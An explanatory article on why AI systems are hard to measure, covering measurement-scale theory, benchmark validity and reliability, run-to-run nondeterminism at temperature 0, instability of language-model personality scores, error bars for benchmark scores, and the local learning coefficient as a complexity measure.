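# Why large language models, open-ended reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems are hard to measure

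## What it takes to measure something, and why AI systems make it hard

AI measurement means assigning numbers to properties of AI systems, such as how much electricity a system uses, how many questions it answers correctly, and how capable or dangerous it is. Developers rely on these numbers when deciding what to release, and buyers when choosing between products. Law has begun to rely on them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks, the field's standard tests, as indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk. Capability and danger are harder to measure in principle than electricity use, which an ordinary meter records. The theory of measurement that physicists and psychologists have developed since the late nineteenth century helps explain why.

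### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, the program picks one token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on stored numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

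An agent is an AI system that acts in an environment over many steps and receives the results of its actions. The environment may be a board game, a simulated landscape or a computer on which the agent can run commands. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent receives a new situation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number that scores the result. The training procedure adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. Many current agents are language models connected to software that carries out the actions they write. Several agents that share an environment form a multi-agent system.

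A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

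### Numbers that preserve relations

Lay two straight rods side by side with one pair of ends flush. At the other end one rod sticks out, or neither does. This comparison needs no ruler and no numbers, yet the measurement of length rests on it. The representational theory of measurement, the most influential mathematical theory of the subject according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, defines measurement as a mapping from objects and the relations among them to numbers and the relations among those. The mapping has to preserve the relations:

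a ≽ b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b)

Here ≽ means "is at least as long as", and φ is the rule that gives each rod its number.

Such a rule exists only if the comparisons are transitive (if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c) and complete (for any two rods, a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both). Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call a relation with both properties a weak order. For a finite collection, these two properties are also sufficient. We can number each rod by counting the rods in the collection, itself included, that it equals or exceeds in length. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity every rod counted for b is also counted for a, so a's number is at least as large. If a is not at least as long as b, then by completeness b is longer. Its count includes every rod counted for a, plus b itself, so b's number is larger.

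Length can fail these conditions when the comparison is too coarse. By eye, rod a may look equal to b and b equal to c, while a looks longer than c, and no set of numbers can reproduce those three judgements. A finer instrument cures the problem. With capability the trouble can lie deeper. Suppose that three AI models have these scores on three tasks:

| Model | Algebra | Translation | Programming |
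|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose we call one model "at least as capable as" another if it scores at least as high on every task. This relation is transitive but incomplete, because it orders none of the pairs in the table. If we instead let the majority of tasks decide, every pair has a winner, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the relation is not transitive. Averaging the scores does produce an order, with all three models tied at 2, but it assumes that a point in algebra is worth the same as a point in translation, and nothing in the comparisons supports that assumption. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists incomplete and non-transitive orderings among the reasons why a single linear scale of capability might not exist.

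### What the numbers permit

Rods can also be laid end to end. If the number for the combined rod must equal the sum of the numbers for its parts, there are far fewer ways to assign numbers, and they differ only in the unit. Switching from metres to feet changes the numbers, but a rod twice as long as another is twice as long in both units. Energy use works the same way, because the total for two training runs is the sum of the energy each one used. There is no agreed way to combine two AI models so that their capabilities add.

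The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which transformations preserve their information. The nominal scale allows the most transformations. Its numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, so any one-to-one replacement preserves the information. The other three scales carry quantitative information, and Perrier gives an example of each from AI.

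| Scale type | Meaningful comparisons | Permitted transformation | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Order and differences | ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | An ability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | ax, with a > 0 | Length in metres | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

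The type of scale limits which arithmetic is meaningful. Suppose that one company's two models have the values 1 and 25 on an ordinal scale, and a rival's two models have 9 and 16. The averages are 13 and 12.5, so the first company seems to lead. But an ordinal scale records only order, so the square roots of these values are equally valid because they keep all four models in the same order. With square roots, the averages are 3 and 3.5, and the rival leads. Stevens accepted that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, but warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

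The interval example in the table is disputed. It comes from item response theory, a family of models used to infer a test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports that some researchers think the inferred abilities support meaningful statements about odds, for instance that one student's odds of answering a class of items correctly are twice another's. Others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the abilities produces an equally valid model. If they are right, the answers determine only the order of the test-takers, and the spacing between them depends on the statistician's choice of model.

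### From a score to an ability

A model that answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly gets twice as many right as one that answers 40%, but it does not necessarily have twice the ability, because evaluators have to infer ability from the score. Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's indication, or reading, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. The digits on a balance are a reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "The mass of this object is 20 ± 1 grams, with a probability of 68%" as an example of an outcome. To get from the reading to the outcome, the person measuring needs assumptions about the instrument, the surroundings and the random error, and different assumptions can lead to different outcomes from the same reading.

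A benchmark score is a reading in this sense. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, shows how much inferring capability from a score depends on the evaluator. Classical test theory takes the average score as the measure of capability, while cognitive diagnosis models estimate which of several specified skills the system has mastered. The two approaches define capability differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

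A good measurement should also be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of an unchanged system agree. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems, rather than from the choice of questions, chance or other sources. A reliable measurement can still be consistently wrong. For example, a language model that judges pairs of answers may always favour the one that comes first, and repeating the comparison will not expose this bias.

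A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. A construct is an abstract property that has to be inferred from indicators. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's capability, which is a construct, with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. One standard check is whether tests of the same construct agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity).

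The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the more evidence is needed to show that it is valid. Salaudeen and colleagues consider two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook goes only a little beyond the test, since the two kinds of problem share techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert goes much further. A score can be good evidence for the first claim and poor evidence for the second, so Salaudeen and colleagues treat validity as a property of a claim in its context. The psychologist Denny Borsboom treats it as a property of the test. In his view, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the results. Truong and Koyejo adopt this stricter condition but add that test data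 alone cannot establish it, because different causal structures can produce the same answers. In practice, both views require several kinds of evidence.

Evidence of construct validity is often missing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered such evidence, even though the reviewers accepted an author's argument that the design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are only moderately reliable. On 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Errors of a few percentage points would not change the overall finding.

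### Why AI systems strain these ideas

Perrier describes three kinds of current AI systems that are each hard to measure in a different way: language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, reinforcement-learning agents in seemingly open-ended feedback loops with their environments, and multi-agent systems whose behaviour no engineer programmed. As a remedy, Perrier proposes a formal theory of measurement for AI.

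Anyone who has a model's files can read every parameter exactly, without the error involved in measuring a length, but the values alone don't show what the network does with them. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units along with all their connections changes many of the values but none of the outputs. Perrier classes reading the weights as direct measurement and notes that its significance for capability or behaviour remains unclear without further interpretation. Outsiders cannot read the weights of many commercial models and can study only the outputs.

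It is hard to give two agents the same test. Even if they start from the same position, they face different situations once their actions differ, whereas candidates in a written exam all get the same questions whatever they answered before. A chess program that exchanges queens early will rarely face the complicated positions that arise when the queens stay on the board, so its win rate is little evidence of how it would handle them. The score therefore depends on both the agent's skill and the situations its choices produced. If the agent keeps learning during the test, the results of its actions also change the agent being measured.

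Groups raise a different problem, because some properties do not belong to any single member. Testing two agents separately would not reveal whether they use the same word for the same object. The same is true of cooperation, collusion and division of labour. Evaluators therefore have to observe the group rather than add up or average individual scores, and the result may change when one member is replaced. Perrier lists cooperation among the phenomena that still lack a settled formal definition, so evaluators have to decide what counts as cooperation before measuring it.

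Perrier derives four difficulties from this starting point. One is that people want to measure many attributes, including intelligence, capability, interpretability, fairness, robustness and alignment with human intentions. These attributes overlap, and some have no clear definition. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined the phenomenon they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Length has well-established axioms for ordering and adding, but there is often little theoretical basis for combining fairness with robustness, or even for ordering systems by either one.

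AI systems can also change between measurements through new data, further training or adaptation, sometimes in ways that an outsider cannot observe. This makes the concept of reliability harder to apply, because it assumes that the object being measured stays the same. If a model's parameters and surrounding software are fixed, a difference between two runs is noise, which averaging more runs will reduce. But if the developer may have updated the model under the same name, an outside tester who gets two different scores cannot tell whether the model changed or the difference is noise.

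Much of what matters can be observed only indirectly, through benchmark results, usage records, user surveys or the text that a model produces. Psychologists have measured things indirectly for more than a century. Like them, AI evaluators must show that their indicators reflect the construct they want to measure, but they have less assurance that ideas formed for human minds fit the systems under test.

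Finally, results depend on context. A system that is competent in one field or with one kind of user may fail with another, so a statement of its ability is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions. Perrier remarks that simpler physical measurements rarely require this. Careful measurements of length sometimes do, because a metal measuring rod expands as it warms, but an equation for thermal expansion gives the size of the correction. No comparable equation converts a model's score on exam questions into its success rate in a hospital.

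## Giving the same model the same test twice

A language model with fixed weights looks ideal for repeated measurement, because the first test causes no fatigue or learning that could affect the second. Evaluators can also remove the randomness in how tokens are chosen by setting the temperature, which controls it, to 0. The program then always takes the most probable next token, a procedure known as greedy decoding, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

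A model given the same prompt twice often gives different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and letting it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

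### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

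It is less obvious why the order changes between two identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the timing of parallel operations on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects that explanation. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The result for a single row did change when the company multiplied that row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows.

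Batches matter because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number in each batch varies with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip has two processing units and must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request in the batch, the software splits the sum to keep both units busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both units have enough work without splitting, so one unit adds all of a request's numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two results differ in their last digits. The person who sent the request cannot know how many others arrived at the same time.

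Such small differences rarely change a token, because the most probable token usually leads by a wide margin, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once a token differs, the model computes all later probabilities from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote alone with answers it wrote in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched in the stretch after it.

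Differently worded responses can contain the same final answer, so scores vary less than wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models at temperature 0 on 6,596 versions of 902 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed between right and wrong, about equally in both directions, so accuracy showed no systematic shift. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, 2026) found that, for models that call software tools, 0.7% to 2.7% of items changed outcome at least once across reruns.

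Long chains of reasoning and short tests make the problem much worse. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500. Test size explains part of the gap, because independent changes cancel out less in a small test. With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the standard deviation on the examination fell to zero.

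### What it costs to make a model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were then identical. The new routines were slower, taking 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. The company then cut the 55 seconds to 42 by improving one of the routines. LMSYS announced the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's competitor vLLM has a similar mode.

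The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the server used the slower, fixed-order routines for the whole batch, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues instead kept the fast routines and added dummy entries to keep the batch size constant while the model was writing. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than servers using the fixed-order routines.

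The production modes do not yet work everywhere. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token matched to the last bit. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every comparison. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the same mode, using one of its two methods for computing attention, matched only 193 of 296 pairs when the batch changed. Most of these mismatches need not change a token, but they show that a mode described as repeatable may not always be. The group's own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and its scheduling and memory management have a machine-checked proof.

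Even a fix that makes a model's answers perfectly repeatable applies only to one configuration. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) kept the model, prompt and hardware the same and changed only the number format, from BF16 to another 16-bit format. Between 49% and 100% of the answers diverged, depending on the model and benchmark. Even within one configuration, rounding still determines which answer the model repeats when the possible answers are nearly tied.

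Outsiders who test commercial models usually cannot change the server, and many recent models do not let them set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested ten commercial models five times each. Nine offered no temperature control. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0, but its runs agreed no more often than those of the other models. One model is limited evidence about the effect of temperature in general, but it shows that setting the temperature to 0 does not by itself guarantee repeatable results.

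### The same questions in a different order

Changing the input in a way that should not matter is a stricter test of stability than repeating it exactly. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave language models two standard personality questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements and covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements and covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers report 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters in the abstract, but list 29 models in the methods section, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models gave more than two million responses in total.

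In the main experiment, the researchers ran each model at temperature 0 with the statements in 250 random orders. The model saw one statement at a time, but earlier questions and answers stayed in the input, so the order could influence its answers. For each statement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 250 answers. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, so for the largest models the typical change is an occasional step of one point. A trait score averages several statements, so it will vary less than a single answer if the changes are independent.

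The greater stability of larger models may be partly an artefact. Larger models gave more extreme and more socially desirable answers, and Tosato and colleagues note that an answer already at the end of the scale has less room to move. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, also found that larger models were more stable.

Answers varied more between runs when the Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models reasoned before answering, and in OpenAI's open models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Random sampling contributed to this variation, because the experiment ran at temperature 0.6, as reasoning models perform poorly at 0. A longer chain of reasoning gives sampling more chances to change the argument. Reasoning also made most of the Qwen and OpenAI models more certain of the rating they gave. A model can be nearly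 certain of its answer in each run and still answer differently across runs, because its reasoning reached a different conclusion.

Keeping the conversation history in the input made models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent, while the four larger models in the comparison became more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found that history improved consistency in the seven models they tested, so its effect varies between models and test designs.

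Tosato and colleagues tested whether the variability came from using questionnaires written for people. They rewrote the statements for language models, turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects", and found about the same variability. Even if a model's questionnaire answers were steady, other measures of the same trait might not be. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned personas to models and followed them through long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the average self-report for strongly expressed personas moved by only 0.20, while observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the format of the prompt. Two tests of the same construct lack convergent validity when their results diverge like this.

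### Error bars for benchmark scores

Even a model that always gives the same answers gets a somewhat different score on a different set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then estimates how far the score is likely to lie from the average over that population. For n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, and a share p of correct answers, it is

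SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80% of 400 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 76% to 84%.

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 400 questions come in 80 groups of five. If ρ is the correlation between results within a group of m questions, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the factor is √3, which raises the standard error to 3.5 points and widens the interval to about 73% to 87%. With ρ = 1, the 400 questions give only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.5 points. Miller found that correcting for this grouping made the standard error three times as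 large on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate scores suggest, because models tend to find the same questions hard. For example, if model A scores 80% and model B 76% on the same 400 independent questions, treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 points, plus or minus 5.7, which is compatible with no difference. But if both models are right on 288 questions and both wrong on 64, while only A is right on 32 and only B on 16, the scores can be compared question by question. The 352 questions on which the models agree cancel out, and the difference becomes 4 points, plus or minus 3.4, so the same data now favour A. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever two models have answered the same questions. As the review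 by Bean and colleagues showed, few articles that introduce benchmarks use any such test.

Repeated runs reduce another part of the error. At ordinary temperatures, a score varies with the choice of questions and with chance in each answer, and asking every question several times averages out only the chance. In Miller's example, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

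Experts disagree about whether to use temperature 0 instead. Truong and Koyejo recommend it, to remove a source of noise. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of probabilities, temperature 0 turns a question the model would get right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a question at 40% into one it always gets wrong. This removes the randomness in each answer but makes the questions differ from one another as much as possible. The variance of a single run is exactly the same as before, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. Temperature 0 can also bias the score. If the probabilities run evenly from one third to 1, the model is right 67% of the time on average but scores 75% at temperature 0.

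Miller's argument is stronger when an evaluator can run the test several times and wants to know how a model performs at its normal settings. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend repeated sampling with error bars, and FP32 for anyone limited to a single greedy run. Some benchmarks combine greedy and repeated runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, runs its grammar test once at temperature 0 and three times at each model's default temperature, and reports the average and the worst of the three. Repeated sampling is the only option for reasoning models that don't support temperature 0. Agents also need repeated runs, because *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found substantial differences between identical runs even at temperature 0.

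### Context effects that remain after averaging

If 2% of the answers on a 400-question test change between two runs, and each of those eight changes is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the two scores will typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points. Averaging more runs shrinks this error towards zero. It does not remove the effect of the prompt's wording, because every run uses the same wording and the average settles on the score for that wording.

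The effect can be large. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs was 0.24 when the prompt stayed exactly the same and 0.57 when the researchers altered it slightly. Tosato and colleagues cite an extreme case from an earlier generation of models, in which Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that formatting changes that preserved the meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

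Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exams with several questions and several examiners, gives each source of variation its own term. Truong and Koyejo apply it to AI by treating the prompt variant or the run as one of these sources. Suppose changes in wording shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling 400 questions adds a standard error of 2 points. The combined error is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. With 40,000 questions it is still 3.0 points, so reporting only the usual standard error of 0.2 points would greatly overstate the precision. Averaging over ten wordings of the original 400 questions reduces the combined error to 2.2 points.

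Whether such a context effect is error depends on what the score should describe. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do grade-school arithmetic, differences between phrasings are error, and the evaluator should average over wordings that users might choose. If the question is how the model will behave in a particular conversation, the effect is part of what is being measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a score as an observation produced by a model, a test and a protocol at a given time. In Costa's view, the effects of question order and conversation history belong in the record and are not "side effects to be averaged away after the fact".

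*PTCBENCH* (2026) supports this view for personality. Five repeated measurements under neutral conditions gave nearly identical trait scores, but placing the model in a described location or event shifted them. One agent system's conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points in several locations. A change that recurs whenever the context does is a regular feature of the model's behaviour, and someone deploying the model would want to know about it. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) goes further and proposes that a model's personality is a distribution that shifts with the input, rather than a fixed trait.

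Tosato and colleagues' data show that one pass through a questionnaire is a poor basis for a claim about a model's personality. The data do not establish their more pessimistic conclusion, that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. They ran each order only once, so the spread mixes the effect of order with ordinary rerun noise, and the human figures come from published norms, not from people who answered in 250 different orders. If the standard deviation for a statement is 0.3, the average over 250 random orders has a standard error of only about 0.02, so another 250 orders should give nearly the same average. A user, however, has one conversation with the model, and the spread for a single order is still 0.3.

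## The effective number of parameters in a large network

A network's parameter count is exact and shows how much memory the model needs, but it is a poor measure of the trained network's complexity, meaning how much information its parameters hold about the training data. Engineers can often delete many of a network's parameters, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of accuracy. Larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks, but two networks of the same size and accuracy can differ greatly in complexity, for example if one has memorised its training examples and the other has learned a general rule that needs only a small part of its capacity.

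### Many settings, one function

A simple network has one input, x, and two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies x by w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by w₂. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6x for positive x and 0 for negative x. Any other pair of positive weights whose product is 6, such as 0.2 and 30, gives the same outputs. Larger ReLU networks have the same symmetry. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α leaves every output unchanged.

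This symmetry undermines a popular measure of complexity, the flatness of the loss. The loss, which training reduces, measures how far the predictions are from the data. If it stays low when the weights move a little, the weights don't need to be specified precisely, so they seem to hold less information. Suppose that the correct output is 6x, that all inputs are positive with an average square of 1, and that the loss is the average squared error, (w₁w₂ − 6)². When the loss is zero, its curvature (second derivative) is 2w₂² in the direction of w₁ and 2w₁² in the direction of w₂. At the weights 2 and 3, the curvatures are 18 and 8, which add up to 26. At 0.2 and 30, they are 1,800 and 0.08. The network computes the same function at both points, but by this measure the second solution is about 69 times sharper. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) credits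 Dinh and colleagues with showing in 2017 that this problem affects several measures of flatness.

### From curvature to volume

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces curvature with volume. Let w* be the trained parameters, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

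V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain almost as good as the trained one.

In a regular model, different parameters give different predictions, and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions proportionately, so the loss around the best setting is shaped like a bowl. With d parameters, the settings whose loss is within the tolerance ε of the minimum fill a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant factor. Neural networks are singular because they break both conditions, and their λ can be far below d/2.

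Two losses, each with two parameters, show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2. For w₁²w₂², the loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε, which gives a cross-shaped region along both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, so the area scales as √ε(−log ε), and therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

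| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance shrinks the circle's area by a factor of 100 and the cross's area by a factor of only 6 or 7. Counting curved directions at the origin would suggest that w₁²w₂² puts no constraint on the parameters, because its curvature there is zero in every direction. Furman and Lau also interpret λ in terms of information. Once the error is small, specifying the parameters precisely enough to halve it takes about λ more bits.

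Unlike flatness, the LLC stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof of this invariance by Lau and colleagues. Such a change stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive limits, which can alter the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. Rescaling two layers and swapping two internal units are both changes of this kind.

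### How complexity trades off against fit

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner spreads probability over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. The probability that ends up in a region depends on its free energy, F, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives the local form of the formula, for n data points and average loss Lₙ:

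F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

The remaining terms grow no faster than log log n. In a regular model with k parameters, the penalty λ log n becomes (k/2) log n. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that this is the complexity term in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 20, while another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 100. With n = 10,000 data points, their free energies are about 5,184 and 5,821, so the simpler solution is favoured. With a million, they are about 500,276 and 491,382, so the more accurate one is favoured. The preference switches at about 91,000 data points. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ is favoured, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. To leading order, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on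 new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by λ/n.

Developers instead train large networks with gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss to a single setting of the parameters. Whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples settings near w* and measures how much higher their loss is on average:

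λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

The sampler draws weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). A larger nβ shifts the samples more strongly towards low loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to the trained weights w*.

A single weight shows why the formula works. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the sampled values follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate. A direction in which it rises as w⁴ adds 1/4, and a direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing.

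Researchers draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, the program estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The loss averaged over many steps estimates E[Lₙ(w)]. Watanabe proved that the estimate approaches the true value as n grows if β = 1/log n, but his proof assumes exact sampling. Small batches reduce the computation enough to make the method practical, but they make the sampling inexact, so the proof no longer applies.

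### Networks with known answers

Deep linear networks provide a check, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived the learning coefficient for networks of this kind of any size in 2024. They multiply the input by several matrices with no ReLU in between, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Their parameters still have a complicated geometry. The smallest example has two weights and computes w₂w₁x. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs have an average square of 1, its loss is w₁²w₂².

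Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Their LLC estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across several orders of magnitude, and remained accurate when they first had to find a solution by training. The comparison is slightly inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the experiments measured the LLC at one randomly chosen solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that the two can differ and uses a separate formula for typical solutions.

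Furman and Lau also rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within its statistical error. To get this result, they adjusted the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling. In an ordinary trained network nobody knows the right adjustment, so the sampler has to adapt its step sizes as it runs. The true LLC is provably invariant to rescaling, but the estimate is invariant only if the sampler works properly along the stretched directions.

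Nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, so no comparable check exists for these models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each type of model generally needs its own mathematical analysis. Even for three-layer networks, it derives an upper bound instead of an exact value.

### Stages of training

Researchers have used the LLC mostly to follow how a network changes during training. Deep linear networks that start from small weights learn in jumps, and at each jump the matrix they compute becomes more complex (its rank rises). Furman and Lau found that the estimated LLC rose in a step each time the loss dropped, though the jumps were already visible in the loss curve.

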